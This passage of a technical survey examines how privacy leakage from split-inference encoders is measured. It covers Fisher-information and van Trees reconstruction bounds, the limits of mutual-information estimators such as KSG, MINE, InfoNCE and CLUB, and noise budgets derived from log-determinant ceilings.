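### Attackers who use a prior

Most real attackers are biased, because they steer their guesses towards plausible pictures. Suppose the two pixels in the example are independent Gaussians with variance 0.1. Always guessing their mean gives an error of 0.1, far below the Cramér–Rao limit of 0.2525. The best attacker combines this prior with the message and reduces the error to 0.044.

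In 2022, Maeng and colleagues argued that inputs that are harder for an unbiased attacker are harder for any attacker. They supported this with reconstructions that became less recognisable as dFIL fell. In 2023, they replaced the argument with a theorem based on the van Trees inequality:

mean squared error ≥ 1/(average dFIL + Tr(S)/d).

S is the Fisher information of the prior, which measures how sharply the probability density changes between nearby inputs. For independent Gaussian pixels with variance v, Tr(S)/d is 1/v, so with overwhelming noise the bound approaches v, the error of a blind guess. The theorem applies to every attacker, but it bounds only the average error over all inputs. Maeng and colleagues suggest that a device could also compute dFIL for each input and treat the leaky ones separately.

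For real photographs, nobody knows S exactly. Maeng and colleagues estimated it with a neural network, and the estimate became reliable only after they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images themselves. With a standard deviation of 0.01, one attack achieved an error below the supposed minimum. They suspect the network misjudged how sharply the density changes near the edge of the set of realistic images. If the estimate of S is too low, the calculated minimum error is too high, and a user has no easy way to notice.

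Maeng and colleagues set the Fisher method and differential privacy to each guarantee a reconstruction error of at least 0.01 against unbiased attackers. ResNet-18 kept 87.52% accuracy with the Fisher method and 33% with differential privacy.

They also tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews. With 1/dFIL set to 1, an attacker reconstructed "it's a charming and often affecting journey" as "it's cones charmingound often affecting journey closure". With 1/dFIL set to 10, the reconstruction was gibberish, but the model's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell from 91.04% to 82.80% for the earliest split.

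Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, tried to get more from the unbiased case. They compared the true input with another input some distance away, instead of taking derivatives. If shifting the input by ε changes the representation by z, the variance of an unbiased guess in coordinate k is at least

εₖ²/(exp(‖z‖²/σ²) − 1).

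The Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound on reconstruction error is large when two clearly different inputs have nearly the same representation, and it approaches the Cramér–Rao bound as the difference between the inputs shrinks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it guaranteed a substantial error, but an attacker could remove most of that error by rounding every pixel to black or white. For ResNet-18 on the much larger ImageNet collection, noise that lowered accuracy from 57% to 54% gave almost no guarantee, because a reconstruction could have the minimum error and still look identical to the original. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not show that an attacker could produce such a reconstruction.

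### Using the whole spectrum

dFIL adds up the eigenvalues of F, so a few large ones can dominate it. In the two-pixel example, dFIL is 101 because the encoder reveals the total brightness so clearly, and 1/dFIL is only 0.0099. The difference between the pixels is much better hidden, but that hardly affects the figure.

Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, use the whole matrix:

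mean squared error ≥ Tr((average F + S)⁻¹)/d.

The new bound uses the trace of the inverse Fisher information matrix, whereas the 2023 bound uses the inverse of the matrix's trace. The two bounds are equal when all the matrix's eigenvalues are equal, and otherwise the new one is higher. The table shows both bounds for the two-pixel encoder.

| Minimum error per pixel | Unbiased attackers only | All attackers |
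|---|---|---|
| Using the trace of F | 0.0099 | 0.0090 |
| Using the whole of F | 0.2525 | 0.0440 |

The last figure is exactly the error of the best attacker, so here nothing is lost.

Hwang and colleagues also cover encoders that add no noise, for which the older limit is always zero. If moving an input in some direction never changes the encoder's output, whatever the input, an attacker can only guess in that direction from the prior, and the minimum error comes from S alone. Trained networks are rarely completely insensitive to a direction, so they treat an eigenvalue as zero if it is less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. When they raised this threshold to a hundredth, the error of some attacks fell below the calculated minimum. The threshold is a rule of thumb that the proof does not cover, because without noise an attacker can in principle read even a very faint signal exactly.

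Mean squared error is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Hwang and colleagues extended their bounds to any squared distance between features computed from the two pictures. They tested this extension with LPIPS, which measures visual similarity by comparing the pictures' activations in a trained image network.

The experiments tested the bounds on artificial Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. One attack searched for a likely image that matched the representation, and the other used a network trained to invert the encoder. For Gaussian data and a linear encoder, the best possible attack had exactly the predicted mean squared error. On real images, no attack had an error below the bound, though each point averaged only 16 images. The bound was fairly close to the attacks' error for linear encoders and early splits, but often far below it for trained networks split later. Deeper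 layers may be harder to invert than the bound implies, or the attacks may have been too weak. The LPIPS bounds also held, but they barely changed as the representation got smaller, so they are less useful for comparing encoders.

For comparisons, Hwang and colleagues recommend the logarithm of a ratio, the minimum error without the message divided by the minimum error with it. A value of zero means that the message doesn't help. Below 0.01, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but some MNIST digits were still legible at 0.005 because the average of all the training images of a 7 looks like almost any 7. An attacker who learns only the label, which takes at most 3.3 bits, can submit that average. A digit classifier needs the label's information to work, so no defence can prevent this without making the classifier less accurate.

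### FSInfo

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, tried to combine the two approaches. They considered mean squared error too narrow a definition of leakage and mutual information too hard to compute for images. They define leakage as the attacker's certainty, −H(X̂|X), where X̂ is the attacker's guess and X the true input. To calculate it, they assume that the strongest attacker is unbiased, reaches the Cramér–Rao bound and makes Gaussian errors. The errors then have covariance F⁻¹, and the certainty per coordinate is

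FSInfo = average of (ln det F)/(2d) − ½ ln(2πe).

Doubling the noise's standard deviation lowers FSInfo by ln 2 (about 0.69) nats per coordinate. To save computing time, Deng and colleagues shrink the images and keep only the diagonal of F. Keeping only the diagonal can change FSInfo substantially. For the two-pixel encoder, FSInfo is 0.08 nats per pixel with the full matrix and 0.89 with the diagonal, because the diagonal leaves out the strong correlation between the errors in the two pixels.

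FSInfo also differs from the mutual information between the input and the guess, H(X̂) − H(X̂|X), because it leaves out the first term. It therefore keeps falling as the noise grows, instead of settling at zero when the message becomes useless. Rescaling the pixel values also changes it. Taken literally, the definition would count an attacker who always submits the same grey square as perfectly certain. Only the assumption that the attacker is unbiased excludes this case.

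Deng and colleagues trained four image classifiers (VGG-5, VGG-9, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and attacked them with networks trained to invert their representations. For VGG-5 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared four measures of leakage at four split points each. They expressed each measure, and the attacker's mean squared error, as an improvement over the leakiest split. FSInfo correlated with the error at 0.99 for both networks, more strongly than an estimate of mutual information, distance correlation (another measure of statistical dependence) or 1/dFIL.

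Four points are too few to rank the measures with confidence. Unrelated quantities would have a one in twenty chance of a correlation stronger than 0.95 in either direction. The split points also aren't random draws, and any measure that falls steadily from layer to layer will correlate strongly with an error that rises steadily.

FSInfo also tended to rise with the structural similarity between the original and reconstructed images, but for VGG-9 the similarity sometimes fell as FSInfo rose. Deng and colleagues suggest that their attacker failed to use all the leaked information. They may be right, but one could explain away any disagreement between the measure and the attacks in the same way.

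*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025), by the same team, uses both kinds of measure in one defence. The paper calculates how much noise a device must add to reach a target FSInfo, and reports that this much noise badly damages accuracy when the device runs only a few layers. To reduce the noise needed, the defence first removes the low-frequency parts of the image, which people rely on most to recognise it. It then trains the device's layers with penalties derived from mutual information before adding noise.

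### Local slopes and overall uncertainty

For a linear encoder and independent Gaussian pixels with variance v, mutual information and the minimum error depend on the same eigenvalues λ of F:

I = ½ Σ ln(1 + vλ), and minimum error = (1/d) Σ 1/(λ + 1/v).

In this simple case, the two approaches summarise the same list of numbers in different ways. They can differ widely when the encoder is nonlinear, because F describes only how the encoder behaves very close to each input.

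Suppose a pixel's brightness, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, sets the position of a clock hand of length 1. The hand goes round 100 times as the brightness rises from 0 to 1, and the device sends the coordinates of its tip with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Because the hand moves so fast, the Cramér–Rao formula, which uses Fisher information, gives a typical error of 0.00016. But 100 different brightness levels produce each position of the hand, so the attacker can hardly improve on a blind guess, whose typical error is 0.29. The mutual information is about 2.7 nats, which implies a typical error of at least 0.016. This is still well below the actual error, but it is 100 times higher than the Fisher figure.

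Rounding causes the opposite problem. If the device rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, the derivatives are zero almost everywhere. A careless calculation gives F = 0 and an enormous minimum error, although an attacker might learn every pixel to within half a level. The theorems exclude encoders with such jumps, a restriction that mutual information doesn't need. Maeng and colleagues replaced their networks' non-smooth operations with smooth ones.

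The clock example used a general way of turning mutual information into a minimum error. If the attacker has at most I nats about an input with differential entropy h, the mean squared error per coordinate is at least

exp(2(h − I)/d)/(2πe).

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, apply this idea to the training images of a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise at each training step. Their attacker knows the distribution of images and every training record except one. They criticise Cramér–Rao bounds for excluding attackers who use a prior. This is true of the bounds for unbiased attackers but not of those based on the van Trees inequality. They handle the unknown prior better, by estimating a lower limit on h from sample images with 95% confidence. On four image collections, they could guarantee some error even at privacy settings usually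 considered weak (ε above 10). Like Hwang and colleagues, they can measure the error in pixels or with LPIPS.

The method needs a proven upper limit on I, which Bourne and Allison get from the training noise. It can also lose accuracy because it reduces all the eigenvalues to one total. In the two-pixel example, the mutual information of 1.61 nats gives a minimum error of 0.020, less than half the 0.044 from the full Fisher matrix.

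Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that PAC Privacy allows more general guarantees than theirs, but object that nobody has tested its bounds against realistic attacks. Zhu and colleagues did compare their PAC Privacy upper bounds with a membership inference attack, but not with an image reconstruction attack.

### Attributes and lists of candidates

A guaranteed minimum error for each pixel doesn't protect every property of a picture. In the two-pixel example, the minimum for an unbiased attacker's typical error is 0.5 for each pixel but only 0.1 for their sum. If the sum is the secret, for instance because it shows whether a room's light was on, the large error per pixel doesn't protect it. Maeng and colleagues left attacks on such properties to future work in both papers. The van Trees inequality can give a minimum error for a smooth function of the input, but the designer has to choose that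 function in advance, whereas a limit on mutual information doesn't require this choice.

Averaging over many pixels can also make a substantial leak look negligible. For independent Gaussian pixels and a linear encoder, the mutual information is at least d/2 times the logarithmic ratio that Hwang and colleagues recommend. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a ratio of 0.009 implies at least 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. Identifying one of the dataset's 60,000 images takes only 15.9 bits. Even if the reconstruction is an unrecognisable blur, an attacker with a list of candidate images may still be able to pick out the right one.

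Tokens always come from such a list. Suppose the earlier vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has embeddings with 1,280 coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the device adds noise with variance 25. If we treat the embedding as a continuous Gaussian vector, the van Trees inequality gives a minimum error of 0.96 per coordinate. A blind guess has an error of 1, so the message appears nearly useless to an attacker.

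But two embeddings typically lie about 51 units apart, ten times the noise's standard deviation. The nearest-neighbour attack therefore recovers the right token, and with it the exact embedding, more than 97% of the time. The inequality gives the wrong answer here because it requires inputs with a continuous density, and only 128,256 embeddings are possible. For the same noise, the Gaussian formula for mutual information gives up to 25 nats, more than the 11.76 nats in a token, so it correctly gives no guarantee of protection.

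## Whether mutual information can be estimated from samples

Engineers rarely know the true mutual information between an input and its noised representation, so they usually estimate it from a few thousand pairs of inputs and representations.

The direction of the error matters for privacy because an underestimate makes a leaky system look private, while an overestimate leads engineers to add more noise than they need. Guaranteeing a maximum success rate for an attacker requires an upper bound on the mutual information, but most neural estimators give lower bounds.

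### Nearest-neighbour estimators

The oldest estimators still in common use are based on the distances between samples. The density must be high where a sample's neighbours are close. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator converts the average logarithm of these distances into an entropy estimate. One could estimate mutual information by applying it three times to calculate h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y), but the three errors would not cancel.

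KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004, reduces this problem by using the same distance for all three entropies. For each pair, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair. It then counts how many other inputs lie within that distance of the pair's input (nₓ) and how many other outputs lie within that distance of its output (nᵧ). If input and output are closely related, both counts stay small. The estimate from N pairs is

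ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nᵧ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

With k = 1, the KSG estimate is highest when every count is zero, at about ln N + 0.58. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate therefore can't exceed 9.8 nats, however much the representation reveals. Even below that limit, it tends to be too low, because KSG treats the density as constant within each neighbourhood and misses any relationship finer than the spacing between samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, cite earlier work showing that KSG needs exponentially many samples when the dependence is strong.

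Mireshghallah and colleagues obtained their values for Shredder with the Information Theoretical Estimators Toolbox, using a method that treats mutual information as the divergence between true pairs and mismatched ones. By default, the toolbox estimates this divergence as roughly

d × average of ln(ν/ρ),

where ρ is the distance from a true pair to its k-th nearest true pair, ν is the distance to its k-th nearest mismatched pair, and d is the number of coordinates in the input and representation together. Because of the factor d, the sample size doesn't cap the result, and small errors in the distances become huge.

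For VGG-16, d is about 175,600 if the photographs were 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. If Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the default method, their estimate of 28,732 bits would mean only that mismatched pairs were about 12% farther away than true ones. A 1% change in the ratio of those distances would shift the estimate by about 2,500 bits, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

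### MINE

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *MINE*, replaced distances with a neural network, usually called a critic. This is the lower bound in Eguard's training loss:

average of T(x, y) − ln(average of e^T(x, y′)),

where T is the critic's score, y is the true output for x, and y′ is the output for some other input. With exact averages, it equals the true value when the critic's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the pair is as a true pair than as a mismatched one.

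The guarantee can fail when the averages are calculated from a batch of samples. Suppose a device sends a token without noise, and all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With the best critic, e^T is 128,256 for a matching pair and zero for any other. A randomly formed pair matches with probability 1 in 128,256, so the exact average of e^T over such pairs is 1 and its logarithm is zero. But a batch of 1,024 randomly formed pairs contains no match 99.2% of the time. The calculated average is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the estimate is infinite. Real critics give finite scores, so their estimates are erratic rather than infinite.

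Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that this is a general problem. For the best critic and a large number n of mismatched pairs, the variance of MINE's second term is at least about

(e^I − 1)/n,

as *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) puts it. Getting the standard deviation down to 1 nat therefore takes about e^I mismatched pairs. That is 128,000 for a fully exposed token and 485 million for a representation that carries 20 nats. Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits how large the scores in the second term can be. This lowers the variance but introduces a bias.

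*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) concludes that MINE is unlikely to overestimate mutual information, but the argument assumes a very large sample. The conclusion also does not help with privacy, where the danger is underestimating leakage.

### InfoNCE

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the critic f a batch of K inputs and their K outputs, and tests how well it can match them. The estimate is the average over the batch of

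ln[ e^f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ].

This is also a lower bound on the mutual information. According to *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), the bound is popular largely because its estimates vary much less than those of the alternatives.

The estimate is stable, but it can't exceed ln K. The numerator is one of the K positive terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed K. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives the same limit, but it doesn't matter for the physical systems studied there, which share at most a few bits.

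With a batch of 1,024, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 6.93 nats, but a token can carry 11.76. Someone who took 6.93 nats as the true value would calculate that an attacker could succeed at most 64% of the time, even if the device sent every token without any protection. An estimate of 11.76 nats would require a batch of at least 128,256.

The limit can also distort values well below ln K. Smith's all-or-nothing program reveals a 64-bit secret one time in eight, so the mutual information is 8.17 bits. With a perfect critic and a batch of 1,024, InfoNCE can count only 10 bits instead of 64 for each exposed secret, so its average is 1.42 bits. A reader could not tell from this figure that the limit had affected it. Taking 1.42 bits as the true mutual information gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the success rate of an attack that actually succeeds 12.5% of the time.

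### CLUB

PrivaScissors and Eguard both use CLUB, which Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, designed as an upper bound for training systems to leak less. PrivaScissors applies it to a decoder's guesses about the input. The original version instead uses p(y|x), the probability or density of output y given input x:

average of ln p(y|x) − average of ln p(y′|x).

If p(y|x) is known exactly, CLUB's result is never below the true mutual information. The exact calculation subtracts the average of ln p(y), where p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all inputs. CLUB instead averages ln p(y|x) over all inputs, which by Jensen's inequality is never greater than ln p(y), so it subtracts no more than the exact calculation does.

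Usually p(y|x) is unknown, and a network learns an approximation q(y|x). Cheng and colleagues prove that the CLUB estimate is still an upper bound if q is at least as close to the distribution of true pairs as to the distribution of mismatched pairs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first divergence minus the second equals I minus the estimate, so the condition holds exactly when the estimate is at least I. Checking the condition therefore requires already knowing whether the estimate is an upper bound.

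Cheng and colleagues also show that if the condition fails, the estimate is off by less than the divergence between p(y|x) and q(y|x), but that divergence is unknown too. In the worst case, the network ignores x and gives the same probability to true and mismatched outputs, so the CLUB estimate is zero for any system.

### How a weak critic hides a leak

The four-city example shows the effect of a weak network. Suppose a network has learned only which state each city is in. The table compares it with a perfect network, using exact averages to exclude sampling error. The last column gives the upper limit on how often the city could be named correctly if each estimate were the true value. These figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a publication.

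| Estimator | Estimate (nats) | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MINE, perfect critic | 0.446 | 70% |
| MINE, critic that knows only states | 0.193 | 54% |
| CLUB, true probabilities | 0.876 | 88% |
| CLUB, model that knows only states | 0.416 | 68% |
| Either, network that learned nothing | 0 | 25% |

The best attack succeeds 70% of the time, so the ceilings of 54%, 68% and 25% are all false. The 88% ceiling from CLUB with the true probabilities is valid but loose. A worse network makes the system appear more private, so a designer who wants a good score has no reason to improve the network.

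Several privacy evaluations nevertheless rely on lower bounds. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) uses MINE to measure leakage when many devices train a shared model and the server sees only the sum of their updates. *Information Theoretic Evaluation of Privacy-Leakage, Interpretability, and Transferability for Trustworthy AI* (Kumar, Moser et al., 2021) approximates leakage by maximising a lower bound. Either method could give evidence that leakage is high, but not that it is low.

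The encoder in *Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise of known variance, which gives a true upper bound on the mutual information. The paper also describes a closer approximation, which subtracts a correction estimated by a second network. If that network overestimates the correction, the result can fall below the true value.

### No large lower bound without many samples

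McAllester and Stratos proved that the trouble isn't confined to particular estimators. Consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number which, for every possible distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. With 50 or more samples, the number it returns will be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is.

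The proof relies on values too rare to appear twice in a sample of size N. If a variable has an enormous number of such values, they can be replaced with a much smaller set in which repeats are still unlikely. As in the birthday problem, the size of this set must be proportional to N². The pattern of repeats in the sample looks the same as before, but the entropy is now at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A method that reliably avoids overestimating mutual information for the smaller set therefore can't report more than this limit for the larger one.

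The limit hardly matters for a single token, since it is already 12.8 nats with 50 samples, but it does matter for photographs and whole prompts. With 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits, so the 302 bits that Shredder reports for LeNet without noise must depend on the estimator's assumptions. Guaranteeing 302 bits from samples alone would take more than 10⁴⁴ images.

Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality in the proof. The corrected bound grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

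### No upper bound from samples alone

The theorem concerns lower bounds on mutual information, but a privacy claim needs an upper bound. Samples alone can't provide an upper bound either if they may be missing rare inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in N has about a 37% chance of never occurring in N samples.

Suppose a device hides prompts perfectly, except that a bug makes it send one in 10,000 unprotected. An engineer who tests 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no sign of the bug, in which case the data are the same as for a device that leaks nothing. But if each prompt contains 1,000 independent tokens, uniform over the vocabulary, the true mutual information is 1.18 nats. If the input were continuous and the bug sent it without noise, the true value would be infinite, however rare the bug.

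When the input and output each have a limited number of possible values, one can calculate an honest interval. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) first bounds how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities. If the input has Mₓ possible values and the output Mᵧ, then

n = (2/ε²) ln((2^(MₓMᵧ) − 2)/α)

samples are enough to keep the sum of all the differences below ε with confidence 1 − α. For the four cities, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes about 2,800 samples. For a token and an attacker's guess at it, each with 128,256 possible values, it takes 2.3 trillion.

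The entropy of the input is an upper bound on the mutual information and requires no samples of the output, but it is no lower for a well-protected system than for an unprotected one. A tighter upper bound requires some knowledge of the mechanism, such as the exact distribution of the noise. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) use this distribution in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* to bound the mutual information from above and below.

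### Tests on data with a known answer

An estimator without guarantees may still work well in practice. Researchers test this on artificial data for which they can calculate the true mutual information. Cheng and colleagues used 20-dimensional Gaussian data, and a distorted version of it, with true values from 2 to 10 nats. MINE and InfoNCE mostly underestimated these values and CLUB mostly overestimated them, with CLUB the closest on average. The batch size was 64, so the InfoNCE estimates could not exceed 4.16 nats.

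McAllester and Stratos used 128 dimensions and batches of 128 samples. Their method estimates mutual information by fitting one model to X and another to X given Y, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low.

| True value (nats) | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
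| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These results are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to come as close as possible to the known answer, which nobody can do with a real system, where the true value is unknown. The results in the last column also benefit from models that suit Gaussian data.

They then applied their method to English–German translation pairs and estimated 54.7 bits. As a control, they shuffled the pairs, which should reduce the mutual information to zero, and the estimate was −2.6 bits. An error of that size is small relative to 54.7 bits, but it would be too large to confirm that a defence leaks less than a tenth of a bit.

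Song and Ermon found a similar pattern with tests that don't require the true value, such as whether the estimate doubles for two independent copies of the data. No method passed every test. Methods that model the data's distribution did badly when the mutual information was small, and methods that train a critic did badly when it was large.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and broadest comparison. It includes MINDE, which trains a diffusion model to remove noise from X with and without access to Y, and calculates mutual information from the difference. On artificial data with one to three dimensions and true mutual information up to 10 nats, nearest-neighbour estimators beat the critics and needed much less computation. MINDE performed best at high dimensions and large mutual information,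 but it needed the most samples and tended to overestimate with too few.

More data did not always reduce the error. In one dimension, InfoNCE's average error was about 1.1 nats with both 2,000 and 10,000 samples. Every estimator's results levelled off when the true mutual information was high, even for two correlated Gaussian variables, where mutual information depends only on the correlation. Foresti and colleagues attribute this partly to numerical precision. A correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, so beyond that point an error in the sixth decimal place changes the result substantially.

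Foresti and colleagues tested MINDE on correlated Gaussian data in 64 dimensions, where the true mutual information was 128 nats, and it estimated about 100. When they stretched each coordinate so that its values were spread evenly, the estimate was only about 50 nats, even though stretching can be undone and so removes no information. A defence that merely reshaped its output in this way could appear to have halved the leak.

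For more realistic data, Foresti and colleagues paired images in a controlled way so that they shared only their class or their brightness. The table gives the errors, in nats, at the highest true mutual information in each test. NWJ is closely related to MINE.

| Data | True value | MINE | NWJ | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, same class | 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| Handwritten digits, related brightness | 5.0 | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 |
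| CIFAR-10, compressed to 16 numbers, same class | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, compressed to 512 numbers, same class | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | failed |

KSG and InfoNCE took too long on the uncompressed digits. On the 16-number embeddings, KSG was never off by more than 0.01 nats. On the same embeddings, a weighted version of the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator had an error equal to the true value at every level tested, as it would if it always returned zero. Another version of MINDE was off by 4 nats when the true value was zero. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best everywhere.

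### Reducing the dimension first

The good results on CIFAR-10 depended on compressing the images. The critics failed completely on the raw images, which surprised Foresti and colleagues because a critic should in principle learn to compress its input by itself. They recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators.

Following this advice can understate privacy leakage. By the data-processing inequality, compression can only lower the mutual information, so even an accurate estimate for the compressed data may be far below the true value for the originals. This was not a problem in the CIFAR-10 test because the paired images shared only their class, which the compression kept. But a user's photograph and its noised representation may also share details such as a face or a street sign. If the compression removes these details, the estimate omits them, but an attacker can still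 use the full representation.

Compression is safest when the data have few underlying degrees of freedom. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tests this case with 500-dimensional data generated from 10 hidden variables, using critics that compress each side before scoring. But low dimension alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In one of the study's 10-dimensional tests, every estimator gave too low a value even with unlimited samples.

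Sliced mutual information avoids training a compressor. It projects X and Y onto random directions θ and φ, measures the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many directions:

average over θ and φ of I(θ·X; φ·Y).

Each term in the average involves only two numbers, so KSG can estimate it well. The average is zero only if X and Y are independent. Researchers have used it to study neural networks and to audit differential privacy.

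Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, show why a small sliced mutual information is little evidence that leakage is small. Suppose X consists of d independent Gaussian coordinates and Y is an exact copy. The mutual information between them is infinite, but two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the projections of X and Y onto them are almost unrelated. By their formula, an embedding of 1,280 such coordinates, sent without noise, has a sliced mutual information of about 0.0004 nats.

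Sliced mutual information also violates the data-processing inequality. Replacing every coordinate of a vector with a copy of one of them lowers the mutual information but can raise the sliced version. Semenenko and colleagues stress that sliced mutual information is a different measure of dependence, not an approximation to mutual information.

A variant uses the most informative directions instead of averaging over random ones, but it still misses information that is spread evenly across coordinates. In the earlier example of 1,280 independent coordinates, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 to 100, the best single pair of directions carries 0.005 nats out of a total of 6.4.

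### Reading a reported value

Someone who finds a mutual information figure in a paper about a privacy defence can check it in five steps:

1. Identify the estimator, and whether it ran on the full representation or on a compressed or sliced version.
2. Work out which way it errs. MINE and InfoNCE give lower bounds, so a low value can't support a privacy claim. CLUB gives an upper bound only if the probabilities in it are exact, and nearest-neighbour methods guarantee neither direction.
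3. Compare the value with what the sample size allows, which is ln K for InfoNCE and about ln N + 0.58 for KSG. A value close to the limit may stand for a much larger leak.
4. Check that it doesn't exceed the entropy of the input, such as the 11.76 nats in a single token.
5. Look for controls with a known answer. Shuffled pairs should give zero, and clean token embeddings should give the token's full entropy. If the estimator misses most of the information in a clean embedding, a low value for the noised one is no evidence of privacy.

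## Whether knowing the noise gives a trustworthy upper bound

Samples alone can't prove that a device leaks little, but the defender also knows the noise, having chosen it. Part of the calculation is therefore exact, and the other part has a proven upper limit that depends only on the covariance matrix of the clean representation, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

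### Output entropy minus noise entropy

If the noise N doesn't depend on the input, the earlier formula I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X) becomes

I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(N).

For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ_N, the second term is exactly ½ ln det(2πe Σ_N), where det is the determinant. If the noise depends on the input, the defender can still easily average the noise entropy over inputs.

The calculation must use the noise as an attacker sees it. Shredder's noise, for example, has far less entropy than the Laplace formula gives, because its values follow a saved order.

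The output entropy h(Y) remains hard to compute, but an upper bound on it is enough for a privacy guarantee.

### The log-determinant ceiling

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance. To prove this, let P be the distribution of the output and G the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The logarithm of G's density is a constant minus a quadratic function, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance and is the same under P as under G. The divergence between them is therefore

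D(P‖G) = h(G) − h(P).

Divergence is never negative, so h(P) can't exceed h(G).

When the noise is independent of the input, the output's covariance is the signal covariance Σ_S plus the noise covariance Σ_N. Subtracting the entropy of Gaussian noise from the largest possible output entropy gives

I(X;Y) ≤ ½ ln det(I + Σ_S Σ_N⁻¹),

where the I on the right is the identity matrix. For a single coordinate this is the earlier formula ½ ln(1 + signal-to-noise ratio).

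The proof uses nothing about the inputs except the covariance of their representations, so the upper bound holds whether the inputs are photographs or tokens, and whether their representations are spread smoothly or clustered. The bound is exact if the clean representation is Gaussian and too high otherwise.

The bound can be uninformative if the noise isn't Gaussian. With independent Laplace noise in each coordinate, the same argument gives an upper bound that never falls below 0.072 nats per coordinate, however large the noise. For 1,280 coordinates, that is about 93 nats, far more information than a token contains.

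### Choosing the noise for a budget

Xiao and Devadas turned the ceiling into a recipe for adding noise. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the clean representation along its principal directions, which are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and let B be the budget, the most mutual information the defender will allow. The device adds independent Gaussian noise along each direction, with variance

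eᵢ = √λᵢ (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)/(2B).

The mutual information is then at most B. The proof takes two lines, of which the first uses the fact that ln(1 + x) never exceeds x:

½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/eᵢ) ≤ ½ Σ λᵢ/eᵢ

½ Σ λᵢ/eᵢ = B Σ √λᵢ/(√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) = B.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other allocation that satisfies ½ Σ λᵢ/eᵢ ≤ B has a smaller total noise variance.

Suppose a representation has variances of 9 and 1 along its two principal directions, and the budget is 0.5 nat. The noise variances are proportional to the square roots, 3 and 1, which makes them 12 and 4. The table compares this allocation with two alternatives. The third row was calculated numerically by setting the log-determinant ceiling to 0.5 nat instead of the linearised bound ½ Σ λᵢ/eᵢ.

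| Method | Noise variances | Total noise | Linearised bound (nats) | Ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Devadas's formula | 12 and 4 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Equal noise, same linearised bound | 10 and 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Least noise for a ceiling of 0.5 | 8.1 and 3.5 | 11.6 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The formula adds a fifth less noise than the equal-noise approach under the same bound, but the linearisation leaves some of the budget unused. The unused share is almost zero for strict budgets, such as 0.01 nat, where the ceiling is 0.0099 nat.

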